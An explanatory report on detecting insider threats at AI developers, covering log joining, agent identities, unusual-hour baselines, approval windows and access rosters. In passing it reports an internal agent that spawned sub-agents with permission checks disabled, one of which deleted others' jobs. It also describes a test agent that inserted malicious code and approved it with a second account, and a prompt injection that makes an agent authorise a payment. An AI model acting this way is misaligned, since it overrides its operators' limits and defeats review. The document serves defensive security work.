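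The review also suggests that counting flags for each platform could have caught the fault early. Red-teamers spent those months trying to provoke the kind of exchange the filters exist to stop, which should have produced dozens or hundreds of flags, but none reached the reviewers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's disclosure, argues that a gap that stopped its own logging is not minor, whatever the outcome. That seems right, because Anthropic had no way of knowing the outcome for eleven months.

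Access logs need the same kind of test. A monitoring account can open a dummy file in the weights store once a day, and if no joined record arrives within an hour, someone should investigate the logging. The developer should also ensure that no single setting controls both a safeguard and the record of what it did.

### Work that AI agents do under a person's name

The "acting for" row in the engineer's record was trivial because she did the work herself. She might instead have handed the repair to an AI agent, a model that plans a task and runs commands without waiting for a person at each step. If the agent used her login, the log would list all of the agent's actions under her name.

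Anthropic had a worse version of this problem, in which neither name was on record. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start others with permission checks turned off, and these also ran unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, and people noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. ai.rud.is reports that the company admits it cannot confirm this, because there is no record to check. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped agents from skipping permission checks.

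A developer can avoid this by giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that expire when the task ends. The joined record then lists the agent and its model version under "who" and Engineer 2041 under "acting for." When an agent starts other agents, each one gets its own entry, which names the engineer and links to the agent that started it. An agent should have only the access its task requires, even if the engineer has more, and it shouldn't inherit her place on a roster. If the company wants agents to read weights, the roster should state which agents may do so and for what work.

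Agents also need their own baselines. Suppose the engineer opens sensitive files 40 times a day between nine and six, and her agent opens them 600 times a day, evenly around the clock. If their records are pooled, 375 of the 640 daily events, nearly three in five, fall outside her working hours. Access at ten past three in the morning would then look normal, and a thief using her password at that hour would not trigger an alert. The agent's baseline should depend less on time of day than on which systems it touches, how much it reads, how many other agents it starts, and whether it deletes things.

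The person recorded as delegating a task to an agent is answerable for assigning it, but the record does not prove that she wanted what the agent then did. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a web page of product reviews in which an attacker has hidden a line stating that the user has authorised a payment. If the agent obeyed that line under the user's own login, the log would show that the user paid. To sort out such cases, they recommend keeping the prompts, the identifiers and hashes of the documents an agent retrieved, and the responses from its tools. Their paper covers finished applications and leaves out attacks during training, but the same records would help on a training cluster. They would also help if an operator told an agent to copy a checkpoint and then blamed the agent, because the stored instructions would show that the operator had ordered the copy.

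Many insider-risk programmes do not yet cover agents. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, found that most US government frameworks define an insider as a person, so a model with access to classified networks may fall outside them. They want agencies to monitor such models continuously and revoke their access when they misbehave. They also call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. This is reasonable as a description of the harm, since government definitions of insider risk already include accidental damage, but it is a poor guide to which records are needed. An agent has no home time zone, and a hundred copies of it can work at once, so thresholds designed for people would generate constant alerts.

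### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic's safety roadmap sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for centralising the company's development logs and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The roadmap calls this "moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state". Its 19 October update marked other goals as complete or retired and left this one open. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, these are goals against which Anthropic will publicly grade itself, not hard commitments. The timing reflects Anthropic's view that AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

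In August, Anthropic reported that automated monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of the most sensitive clusters (quoted in the newsletter thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

Monitoring here means that a model reads a sample of the traffic. The sample was 25% of potentially impactful steps by the most common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If the monitor picked requests independently at the 0.2% rate, it would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one request from an agent that made 100, and about an 86% chance for an agent that made 1,000. Anthropic excluded some non-coding use from monitoring entirely but logged most of that traffic, so investigators could still review it after a tip.

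A developer has to test how accurately a model can pick out misuse in such records, but even an accurate model will miss activity that never reaches the central store. The public goal doesn't define "critical" activities or specify what share of them the records must cover by January, and Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers. An outside assessor with access to the full roadmap could ask what fraction of the systems in the inventory send records to the store, and how long the company takes to notice when one stops. The inventory should also include the store itself. Its administrators could see and perhaps alter the evidence about everyone else, so another team should review their access and the access of the AI that searches the records.

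Outsiders know even less about record-keeping at other AI developers. The Next Web wrote in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards, although Anthropic had disclosed its failures partly to prompt others to look for the same gaps.

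## Access at unusual hours

Once a developer has joined its records, login time is the easiest of the three signals to compute, because every log entry includes a time. It is probably also the weakest evidence, though how weak depends partly on which hours the developer counts as unusual. Security teams have three ways of deciding that.

### Fixed hours, personal habits and team shifts

The simplest definition is a fixed rule that treats any access outside company hours as unusual. *Insider Threat Control* (2011), from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Insider Threat Center, gives a rule that alerts when a named person connects remotely between 5 p.m. and 8 a.m. Some newer detectors still use fixed hours. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) describes a neural network whose inputs include how long after a nine-to-five day each login came and whether it fell on a weekend.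 A fixed rule needs no history, staff can easily understand it, and they can't shift it by gradually changing their habits. But nine to five on weekdays covers only 40 of the week's 168 hours, so the rule treats the other 76% as unusual.

A personal baseline compares each login with that person's own history. *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis*, a 2013 paper by Flynn, Clark and colleagues from the same research group, counts a 9 a.m. login as out of hours for someone who normally works from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. This approach suits people with odd but regular habits, but it needs weeks of history and doesn't account for shifts.

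A team baseline compares a login time with the hours of colleagues who do the same job in the same place, and then with the on-call schedule. It can be used from a new employee's first day and accounts for most night repairs, but it can miss one person's odd behaviour in a large team with varied habits.

The definitions disagree about quite ordinary sessions at the hypothetical developer, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

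| Session | Fixed San Francisco hours | Personal baseline | Team baseline with on-call shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 2041 repairs a crashed run at 03:10 on a Sunday, while on call | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| A London engineer logs in at 11:10 on a Monday, 03:10 in San Francisco | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| A researcher who works from two until ten logs in at 21:00 on a Tuesday | Flag | No flag | Flag, if her colleagues work days |
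| Someone logs in as that researcher at 09:00 on a Wednesday | No flag | Flag | No flag |

The last session could be an intruder with her password, and only the personal baseline flags it. A sensible arrangement uses the personal baseline to find odd sessions, the on-call schedule to explain them, and the team baseline for people without enough history. Fixed hours still make sense for a few actions that a company can confine to the working day, such as routine changes to a public system prompt.

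### Why clock times need their own arithmetic

One way to build a personal baseline is to average someone's login times and set a window around the average. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a proposal for strengthening password logins, describes a window of this kind, for example 20:00 to 21:00. Averaging fails when logins fall on both sides of midnight. If an engineer logs in at 23:00 one night and 01:00 the next, the arithmetic mean is (23 + 1) / 2 = 12, or noon.

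The error arises because a clock is a circle and the ordinary mean treats it as a straight line. The circular mean turns each time into an angle, at 15 degrees an hour, so that 23:00 is 345 degrees and 01:00 is 15 degrees. It then adds up the sines and the cosines of the angles and finds the direction they point in together:

mean angle = atan2(sum of sines, sum of cosines)

Here the sines are −0.26 and +0.26, which cancel, and the cosines are both 0.97. The combined direction is 0 degrees, which is midnight.

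Even the correct mean can be a poor summary of login times. Suppose the engineer logs in at 10:00 every morning and again at 20:00 to check on a training run. Her circular mean is 15:00, when she never logs in. A baseline therefore has to describe how her logins are distributed over the whole day. A kernel density estimate does this by centering a small smooth curve, which wraps past midnight, on each past login time on the 24-hour clock and adding the curves together. The total is high at hours when she often logs in and close to zero at hours she avoids.

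The usual shape for the hill is the von Mises curve, a bell curve bent round a circle. *CircaFMM* (2026), a paper on daily rhythms in gene activity, uses the same method for the times at which scientists took samples, and gives the formula:

K(Δ) = exp(κ cos Δ) / (2π I₀(κ))

f(t) = average of K(t − tⱼ) over all past logins tⱼ

Δ is the gap between two times, expressed as an angle. I₀(κ) is a constant that makes the area under each hill equal one, and κ sets how narrow the hill is. With κ at about 15, roughly two-thirds of the hill lies within an hour either side of its peak. If an engineer's past logins were at 9:00, 10:00, 11:00, 14:00 and 15:00, the density at 13:00 would be about 7% an hour, so about 7% of her logins should fall in the hour around that time. At 03:10 the density would be practically zero, but five logins are too few to support that figure, which mostly reflects the chosen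 width.

If the hills are too narrow, a login 40 minutes from any earlier one looks strange, and if they are too wide, they extend into the night and make it look busy. *CircaFMM* chooses κ, which sets the width, by leaving out one observation at a time, predicting it from the rest, and keeping the value that predicts best overall. Another approach is to fit a few broad von Mises curves instead of a hill for every login. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) does this for records of daily activities, with a penalty for each extra curve to avoid fitting random variation.

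The circle should usually represent a week rather than a day. *Time functions*, in the documentation for Elastic's log-analysis software, warns that the time-of-day function can't distinguish workdays from weekends and recommends time of week for modelling people's behaviour. The formula is the same on a ring of 168 hours, but κ has to rise to about 715 to keep the hills an hour wide, and the same number of logins is spread over seven times as many hours.

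### Rarity scores and the flood of flags

A density is hard to compare between people, since someone with scattered hours has a low density everywhere. A rank is easier. The software calculates the density at the new login, counts how many of the person's earlier sessions fell at times at least as rare, and works out

rarity score = (1 + number of past sessions at least as rare) / (1 + number of past sessions)

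If an engineer has 999 past sessions and seven of them were at least as rare as the new one, the new session's score is 8 / 1,000, or 0.8%, and software with a 1% cut-off would flag it. When the software scores a past session for this comparison, it should leave out that session's own hill, which would make the session look more ordinary than it was.

Everyone has a rarest 1% of sessions, so a rule based on rank will eventually flag an employee who logs in between 9:00 and 9:30 nearly every day for arriving at 8:40. *Development of monitoring systems for anomaly detection using ASTD specifications* (2022) instead used a fixed threshold. It estimated the density of each user's activity in Microsoft's online services over the 1,440 minutes of the day, and flagged any event in a minute whose density fell below the threshold. A developer can combine the two rules and flag a session only if it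 is in the person's rarest 1% and falls in an hour that holds, say, fewer than one in 500 of their logins.

Without the second condition, a 1% cut-off would create a lot of review work. An operator who opens 20 sessions a week opens 1,040 a year, and the cut-off would flag about 10 of them. For 400 operators, that makes about 4,160 flags a year, or 80 a week, even if all 400 are honest. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,040 hours, more than half of one person's working year. A fixed nine-to-five rule would produce far more flags, 83,200 a year if only four of each operator's 20 weekly sessions fell outside those hours.

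### New staff, travel and changed shifts

Under this formula, a new session gets the lowest possible score when no past session was as rare. That score is 1 divided by one more than the number of past sessions, so a personal baseline needs at least 99 past sessions before a new one can score 1% or less. At 20 sessions a week, that takes about five weeks. *Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times* (2017) used 28 days to learn the login habits of 3,119 users at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which would be slightly too short for a 1% cut-off at 20 sessions a week.

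Until then, the software can blend the new employee's own pattern with the team's. One rule gives the personal pattern a weight of n / (n + 100), where n is the number of sessions so far. At 20 sessions a week, that weight is 29% after two weeks and 67% after ten.

Software that flags logins at unusual hours should account for travel. When a San Francisco engineer visits the London office and logs in at 9 a.m., it is 1 a.m. at home. If the company has the trip on record, the software should score her login on London time. For the first few days it should accept normal hours in either time zone, since jet lag will keep her awake at odd hours. A login at an odd hour from an unexpected country with no trip on record is more worrying because, as *AdaptAuth* notes, attackers may be keeping to their own time zone.

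Habits also change. The Los Alamos paper suggests that some users' behaviour shifted markedly during the 62 days of testing, and recommends refitting the model as new data arrive. A developer could use only the last 90 days of data, and start again when the roster shows that someone has changed shifts. But a patient insider could exploit refitting by starting work half an hour later each week until three in the morning looked normal. The team baseline limits this, as does keeping flagged sessions out of the baseline until someone has explained them.

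Baselines should use the local time in the joined record. An ambiguous time-zone label can still mislead investigators. The xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced gives the time of the second Grok prompt change in "PST". That is about 11:15 UTC if xAI meant standard time, or about 10:15 UTC if it meant Pacific daylight time, which was in effect. Someone who searched the logs for half an hour either side of the wrong time would miss the change.

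### When insiders have acted

The best-known figures are old and differ by type of crime. They come from US Secret Service and CERT studies of cases from 1996 to 2002. The *Insider Threat Study* of banking and finance (US Secret Service and CERT, August 2004) covered 23 incidents, 15 of them fraud, and found that 70% took place during normal working hours. The *Insider Threat Study* of sabotage (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases and found that 58% of the attacks came outside normal hours or on weekends or holidays. The *Insider Threat Study* of government agencies (US Secret Service and CERT, 2008), where most cases were again fraud, reported that 79% of insiders acted at work during normal hours.

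CERT's 2011 paper covers 123 sabotage cases, probably including many of the same ones. It also found that 58% of attacks took place outside working hours, but this excludes the 39% of cases where the time was unknown. Flynn and colleagues had usable information on only 17 of their 46 cases, and in nine of those the saboteur worked remotely and outside their normal hours. They knew the time of day in seven cases, four of which began in the six hours before midnight. None of the attacks with a known day began on a Saturday.

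Stealing a model is closer to theft of trade secrets than to sabotage. CERT's Dawn Cappelli told eWeek that technical staff who steal intellectual property typically take what they work on, using authorised access, at work during normal hours. Most do it within 30 days of resigning. If model thieves behave the same way, an alarm for night logins would miss most of them.

The sabotage figure is also less useful than it looks, because only 43% of the insiders whom Keeney and colleagues studied still had authorised access when they attacked. One of CERT's examples is a software engineer whose employer fired him but left his remote connection open. The next day, outside working hours, he used it to delete files and shut down the company's manufacturing system for four hours. An alert about the hour might have caught him, but closing the connection when he was fired would have prevented the attack.

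None of these studies measured how often honest staff work after hours, so the percentages can't show how much an after-hours login should raise suspicion. If 20% of honest administrators' sessions are after hours, then 58% among saboteurs makes such sessions 2.9 times as common in sabotage as in honest work. If half of honest sessions are after hours, the ratio drops to 1.2. For crimes like the banking cases, where at most 30% happened after hours, the ratios would be at most 1.5 and 0.6, and at 0.6 an after-hours login would be slightly reassuring. CERT warned against applying its 2011 rule to all privileged users, because system administrators typically connect after hours as part of the job. It meant the rule only for people whose behaviour had already caused concern.

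Newer evidence is even less favourable. *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes a 2021 experiment in which 150 employees searched for sensitive information on a live company network, collected it and sent it out. Some had a scenario in which this was part of their job for a government customer. Others had a nearly identical scenario in which the recipient was a competitor, and some of this second group were experts in hacking and defence. MITRE recorded their computer activity in the week of the task and the weeks before and after, collecting over 10 terabytes of data, and concluded that anomaly detection did not help to find insider risk.

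A later analysis, MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), advises organisations not to use out-of-hours work as a risk indicator "unless egregious", and to look for risky activities that occur together. It doesn't define "egregious", but an account normally used during the day that copied checkpoints at three in the morning for a week would surely qualify. The participants were playing a part and had little to lose, so real thieves may work at different hours. But MITRE lists "managed time" among the evasion techniques it collected from them, which suggests that some people consider the time of day when they want to avoid notice. The *Insider Risk Report Q1 2024* (2024) from Cyberhaven, which sells data-protection software, points to location instead. It found that office-based workers were 510% more likely to take data out when logged in from elsewhere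 than from the office.

Much of the research on automated detectors uses simulated companies, so it can't settle whether access at unusual hours is a useful warning sign in real ones. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test set for AI systems that look for insider threats, gives its malicious employees logins between 22:00 and 02:00 on about 45% of their active days, while its ordinary employees log in during the morning and sometimes again around midday. A detector could do well on this test by treating every late login as malicious, but it would then fail at any company with an on-call rota. The CERT datasets that many researchers use are also simulated. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) tested a language model on two of them and cautions that a high anomaly score means only that the model predicted the day's activity poorly, which doesn't necessarily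 indicate malicious intent.

### Night work at AI developers

CERT's warning about system administrators applies more strongly to companies that train large models. A training run lasts weeks and can crash at any hour. If it uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving a crash unfixed from midnight until nine wastes $180,000, so someone gets up to fix it. Repairing a run usually means reading its latest checkpoint, the same file a thief would want. Researchers who are not on call also check their experiments late at night, often from home.

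Unusual hours are also harder to identify when a developer has offices in different time zones. If it has staff in San Francisco, London and Tokyo, their nine-to-five days in winter together cover every hour of the weekday except 08:00 to 09:00 UTC. A single baseline for the whole company would be almost flat, so hardly any hour would look rare. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022), which builds baselines from groups of similar employees, avoided this problem by including staff from only one country. A developer with several offices needs a separate team baseline for each one.

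AI agents also run through the night, under their own identities or, where record-keeping is poor, under a person's. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) asked language models to judge login histories, partly by whether an account showed the breaks that people normally take. At most companies, activity without breaks suggests an intruder or a forgotten script, but at an AI developer it more likely means that an engineer has left an agent running under her login. The company should correct this to keep its records accurate, but it has no reason to treat it as theft.

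### When a rare hour is worth a reviewer's time

The hour of access becomes useful when the session also includes a sensitive action, such as copying weights, editing a system prompt or changing a filter exemption, and no on-call duty or ticket accounts for it. Suppose one in ten of the 4,160 flagged sessions includes a sensitive action, leaving 416. If shifts and tickets explain nine in ten of those, about 42 remain in a year, less than one a week, and a reviewer can look at each of them properly. The real shares will differ, and a developer can measure them by running the rule over last year's logs before switching the alert on.

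Engineer 2041's repair would not produce an alert, since she was on call and had a ticket for the crash. But being on call explains only why she was working at 3:10. If she had copied the checkpoint to her laptop instead of the training cluster, the software should still have sent the session to a reviewer. Otherwise, an insider could wait until they were on call to copy a checkpoint without review.

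Activity after a login also helps show whether it is suspicious. Someone who gets up at night to fix a crash usually leaves other traces, such as messages to colleagues and notes on the ticket. *OrgForge-IT* simulates suspicious logins without any such activity afterwards, so that a detector has to notice what is missing. This is probably realistic, at least for a stolen account, because an intruder has little reason to answer the account owner's messages.

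The reviewer should first ask the account holder whether the session was hers, without assuming that it was. In a third of the sabotage cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, the insider used somebody else's username and password, so an alert would have shown that person's name.

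## Elevated access outside its approved window

When staff have to request elevated access, someone records in advance when it will start and end, so a reviewer can compare a session with those two times. This check doesn't work for standing access, which has no set start or end. For unusual login hours, software has to estimate how unusual each one is by comparing it with other logins.

### The life of an elevation

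Anthropic has published the clearest example at an AI developer, a system it calls two-party control. As Anthropic described it in May 2025, an employee who needs model weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason for the access, and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Because of the key, a stolen password isn't enough to get access. The justification lets a reviewer compare what the employee did with the stated purpose, and it helps most when it cites a ticket that software can look up. The second person decides at the time of the request, so an approval from last month can't cover a copy made tonight. The time-out ends access that people forget to hand back.

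After approval, the window starts, sometimes hours later if the work is planned for the evening, and the employee uses the access. The window expires at the time in the approval record, but the system that holds the weights still has to remove the permission by refusing any further requests from that employee. Many innocent breaches happen between expiry and removal. Finally, somebody reviews the session against the justification.

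Time limits also reduce the amount of access to monitor, one of the benefits Anthropic claims for the control. If the 30 people on the hypothetical developer's weights roster each make five two-hour requests a week, the security team has 300 hours of legitimate access to examine. With standing access it would have 5,040 hours, since any of the 30 could open the store at any time in the 168-hour week.

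Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says that a second employee approves requests for weights "and other sensitive resources", which is broader than the 2025 wording. It also says that privileged cloud accounts must re-authenticate every hour. Anthropic repeated both points in its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, and ai.rud.is found both controls still listed in August. The February and April descriptions omit the justification and the automatic time-out, but each is a single sentence and probably a summary.

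Anthropic redacted a note attached to the control in both reports, citing public safety in February and intellectual property in April. In August it redacted caveats on six of its ten listed controls without saying which six. In 2025 the company had said it still needed to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether some people or systems can still reach weights without a second person's approval.

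Requiring a second approver helps only if that person sometimes refuses requests. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independently audit a share of approvals. They also favour narrow requests. An approver who authorises one defined action knows what they are allowing, whereas adding someone to a powerful group allows anything the group can do.

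Boredom is probably as big a problem as deference. In its February report, Anthropic writes that its employees' review of commands proposed by its coding tool, Claude Code, "appears to be weak" against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic thinks this is probably because nearly every command is harmless, so reviewers grow less cautious. People who approve weights requests are in much the same position. The hypothetical developer would handle 7,800 requests a year, and its approvers could go for years without seeing a dishonest one. The security team could occasionally submit a fake request with a flawed justification and see who approves it.

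### Six breaches that a record can settle

| Breach | Records to compare | Yes-or-no test |
|---|---|---|
| Use before approval | Session log and approval time | Did the person act on the system before anyone approved it? |
| Use after expiry | Session log and end of window | Did the person act on the system after the window ended? |
| Grant outside the approval system | The system's own permission list and the approved requests | Does an account hold a permission that no approved request explains? |
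| Self-approval | Requester and approver, traced to people | Are they the same person? |
| Repeated extensions | All approvals for one person on one system | Do back-to-back windows add up to more than the policy allows? |
| Emergency access with no incident | Emergency log and incident tickets | Was the system free of any open incident at the time? |

The test for the window itself fits on one line. An action by person p on system s at time t is in order if at least one grant satisfies

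person = p, system = s, and approved ≤ start ≤ t ≤ end

Using elevated access is a breach if no approved grant covers the action at the time it happens. This test needs no record of past behavior, so it works on a new employee's first day, and it applies the same rule to everyone. Unlike flags for rare behavior, breaches can fall to almost none if the approval system works, and then a single one stands out.

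If the records are right, a breach shows that someone or something broke a rule. It does not establish motive, and a thief who stays within an approved window passes all six tests.

Self-approval can be hard to detect because one person may control two accounts. In a UK AI Security Institute test described on ai.rud.is, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to approve the change. A check that compared only account names would have missed this. An intruder could do the same inside a company. Barrett and colleagues point out that staff often use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. For very risky operations, they suggest that the requester also confirm on a separate, hardened phone. This doesn't protect against dishonest employees, so a second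 approver is still needed.

Microsoft builds some of these checks into Privileged Identity Management, the part of its Entra identity service that grants temporary administrator roles. Only one of its seven alerts for those roles is rated "High", which calls for immediate action. That alert fires when somebody assigns a role outside Privileged Identity Management, which Microsoft warns "might indicate an active attack". Repeated activation of the same role is rated "Low", although Microsoft also calls it a sign of an attack. Customers choose how many activations trigger the alert, from 2 to 100, and over what period. Microsoft's recommended fix is to make each activation last long enough for people to finish their tasks, so it evidently expects most cases to be innocent.

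None of the seven alerts covers self-approval, use before approval, or use after expiry, presumably because the service should make these impossible. But the systems behind the service may not always end a session on time, so an AI developer that uses it would have to write the after-expiry check itself, using the checkpoint store's log. The developer should also send the alert about assignments made outside the service to someone beyond the default list. Microsoft emails that alert to three groups of administrators, including those best placed to make such an assignment, and customers can switch it off.

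Someone who can edit the approval rules can extend the access window instead of breaking the rules. If an administrator raises the longest allowed window from two hours to 24, a copy that would have been late becomes compliant. Microsoft's security guidance covers these settings for roles that control Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft recommends requiring a justification, two levels of approver, multifactor authentication and a maximum elevation of eight hours, and tells customers to investigate any unplanned change to these settings immediately.

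### Emergency access

Emergency access lets staff skip normal approval during an outage, with a review afterwards. Engineers often call it "break-glass", after fire alarms. A developer needs it because the approval system can itself fail while a training run is down. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting it to the team that keeps the service running, monitoring every use, and testing it regularly. If a company normally ignores network location when deciding whom to trust, they recommend allowing emergency access only from a few rooms with extra physical security.

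Regular tests involve emergency access without an incident, so each test needs its own ticket. An insider could also open an incident ticket to disguise improper access. The reviewer should therefore check whether the incident began before the access, and whether a colleague or an automatic alarm reported it.

Finding out what the person did is harder. Barrett and colleagues explain that a log entry for an unrestricted session on a machine shows little about what followed, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily defeat many tools that record typed commands. They prefer narrow tools that each do one job, so that the log records the exact action. On a training cluster, one such tool could restart a crashed run from its latest checkpoint without letting the engineer read the file, so fewer repairs would need emergency access.

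Google usually leaves the review of emergency access to the team concerned, which may go through the past week's uses at its weekly meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps using the emergency route to reach a resource they don't need. If many people need the emergency route for the same job, the normal route probably doesn't give them the access they need. A central team looks separately for intruders who move from one team's systems to another's, since no single team would see the whole pattern. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer may be too close to the person under review. For weights, where emergency use should be rare, a developer could have both the team and a central reviewer look at every case.

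### A copy that started 45 minutes late

An engineer at the hypothetical developer asks for two hours to copy a checkpoint to a test cluster.

| Time | Event | Breach? | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | She requests access and cites a ticket | No | Nothing |
| 14:05 | A colleague approves access until 16:05 | No | Nothing |
| 14:12 | She opens a session on the checkpoint store | No | Nothing |
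| 16:05 | The window ends but the session stays open | Not by her | Repair: the store should have closed the session |
| 16:50 | A copy of the checkpoint starts | Yes, use after expiry | Repair, and an explanation from her |
| 17:40 | The session closes | No new breach | A check on whether she or a time limit closed it |

The engineer did nothing on the store between 16:05 and 16:50. Treating the idle connection as her breach would punish her for going to a meeting without logging out. The copy at 16:50 was a new action without a valid grant. The store should have blocked it, so the company has to fix that fault whatever she says, but she is the person most likely to know why the copy started then.

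If the cluster was busy, a job she submitted at 15:40 could have waited 70 minutes in a queue, and she may not have been at her keyboard when it began. The record should therefore include both the time someone submitted a job and the time it began. Without the submission time, a reviewer can't distinguish a delayed job from a command typed at 16:50.

The size of the copy helps to test other explanations. Engineer 2041's night repair moved 1.8 terabytes in 42 minutes. At that speed, this copy would have finished at 17:32, and it would have fitted inside the two-hour window if it had started by 15:23. The engineer therefore couldn't reasonably say that the window was too short, but she could say that the copy queued or that she lost track of time.

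Clock errors can explain some late actions. Two systems' clocks may drift apart by seconds or a few minutes, which a developer can allow for with a fixed tolerance of about two minutes. A half-hour tolerance would in effect extend the approved window. Drift can't plausibly explain a 45-minute gap, but a daylight-saving mistake shifts a log by a whole hour. If the store's log ran an hour ahead, the copy really started at 15:50, inside the window. But the same error would mean that the session opened at 13:12, 53 minutes before anyone approved it, so the reviewer can rule out a daylight-saving mistake.

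### Repairing the control first

Sessions often continue after elevated access expires because the system checks permission only when a session opens. Other systems issue a token, a digital pass with its own time limit, which may be longer than the approved window. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend ending sessions at least once a day. That is reasonable for ordinary accounts, but if a system checked permission only at login, someone approved for two hours could keep elevated access for almost another day.

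Anthropic requires hourly re-authentication to limit the damage from stolen credentials. This would also limit overruns to about an hour if each new login checked whether the elevation was still valid. But an engineer who re-authenticated at 15:55, before the window ended, could still start a copy at 16:50, after it had ended. To prevent this, the store would have to check for a valid grant at each new request to read a file, or close every open session when its window ended.

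Before asking the engineer about her open session, the security team should count how many other sessions stayed open past their approved windows. The hypothetical developer approves about 650 elevations a month for access to weights. If 90 of those sessions stayed open too long and they belonged to 25 of the 30 people on the roster, the fault is in the store, and asking people about each session would add little to what a database query shows. If hers was the only one, the team should look at what was different about it. Once engineers repair the store, overruns should fall close to zero, so each alert will be worth reading.

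A repair can take weeks, and a thief who knew about the fault could use it in the meantime. Until the repair is done, the team can ignore idle sessions but should still review every new copy that starts after a window has closed.

Long jobs need a different remedy. If a copy starts properly at 15:40 and needs until 16:22, cutting it off at 16:05 wastes the work already done. The approval system can give the job its own credential that allows it to read only the named checkpoint and expires when the job ends. The engineer's access still expires on time.

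The simpler alternative is a longer window. Microsoft's eight-hour maximum would have covered the copy at 16:50, as would the four-hour maximum in the hypothetical developer's own rules. But longer windows reduce alerts by permitting more access, including access nobody needs. Barrett and colleagues also suggest temporary access that comes with an on-call shift, which spares an engineer from waking an approver but leaves the window open for a week if the shift lasts that long. A developer that lengthens windows whenever somebody overruns will gradually return to standing access. It would do better to measure how long its jobs usually take, including time in the queue, and set the window from that.

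### Access that outlasts employment

Every access window an employee holds ends on the date they leave, even if the approval records list a later date. Any later use of the account is a breach, but a fault in the company's systems may have caused it.

Apple alleged access of this kind in a trade-secrets lawsuit filed on 10 July 2026. According to *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026), Apple claims that Chang Liu, an iPhone engineer who left for OpenAI's hardware division, knew of a software bug that still let him into Apple's internal file servers. Apple says he used it while working at OpenAI to download presentations, hardware designs, manufacturing details and testing procedures, and that he never returned a company MacBook. OpenAI replied that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets".

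This is Apple's version of events, and the files concerned devices rather than AI models, but a similar bug in a checkpoint store would be far more serious. If Apple's version is right, Apple was responsible for the bug, but the downloads were still wrong. Apple quotes a message in which Liu told a colleague still at the company, with a "LOL", that he could get into the storage. If the message is genuine, Liu knew he still had access, whereas an engineer whose session stays open after 16:05 may not know that it is still open.

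The security team can look for this fault on the day someone leaves by trying the old account on every sensitive system and confirming that every login fails. Checking that the staff directory marks the account as disabled isn't enough, since a server with a bug may not check the directory. Two other controls on Anthropic's list would help. Only approved devices can authenticate to systems that hold weights, and sensitive systems reject operations from outside approved network locations. A former employee at home with an unreturned laptop should fail both checks if the company has removed the laptop from its approved devices.

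Apple also alleges that the colleague later helped Liu obtain more information through her own laptop. She still worked at Apple, so neither a check for departed staff nor one for unapproved devices would have flagged her.

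## Access by people outside the named roles

Checking the accounts of departed staff is simple, because none of them should have access. For each access by current staff, a security team has to check whether the system permits it (entitlement), whether the person is on the roster, and whether the person's current task needs it. Any one of these checks can fail while the other two pass.

| What happens at the hypothetical developer | Entitled? | On the roster? | Needed for the task? |
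|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer joins the checkpoint team and repairs a run on her second day, before her manager adds her to the list | Yes | No | Yes |
| An engineer on the roster opens the checkpoints of a model that another team is training | Yes | Yes | No |
| An engineer on the roster is on call, but the store refuses her because an administrator removed the wrong account | No | Yes | Yes |

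A comparison with the roster flags only the new team member, who has done nothing wrong, and misses the engineer who opened another team's model, perhaps out of curiosity. To catch her, the software would have to compare the checkpoint she opened with the one in her ticket. The engineer whom the store refused is no threat, but if she borrows a colleague's login to finish the repair, the log will record the colleague's name instead of hers.

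### Thirty names and 47 accounts

Administrators usually grant permissions to groups, which can contain other groups. A hypothetical developer has 30 people on its roster for access to model weights, but when its security team expands every nested group, it finds 47 accounts that can read the weights.

| Route into the weights store | Accounts | On the roster | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct members of the readers group | 28 | 26 | 2 |
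| On-call group, nested inside the readers group | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Evaluation tools group, nested inside the readers group | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 17 |

The two extra direct members changed teams and kept their access permission. The eight on-call engineers need access to the weights only during a shift. The evaluation tools group has five people and two service accounts, which are accounts that software runs under.

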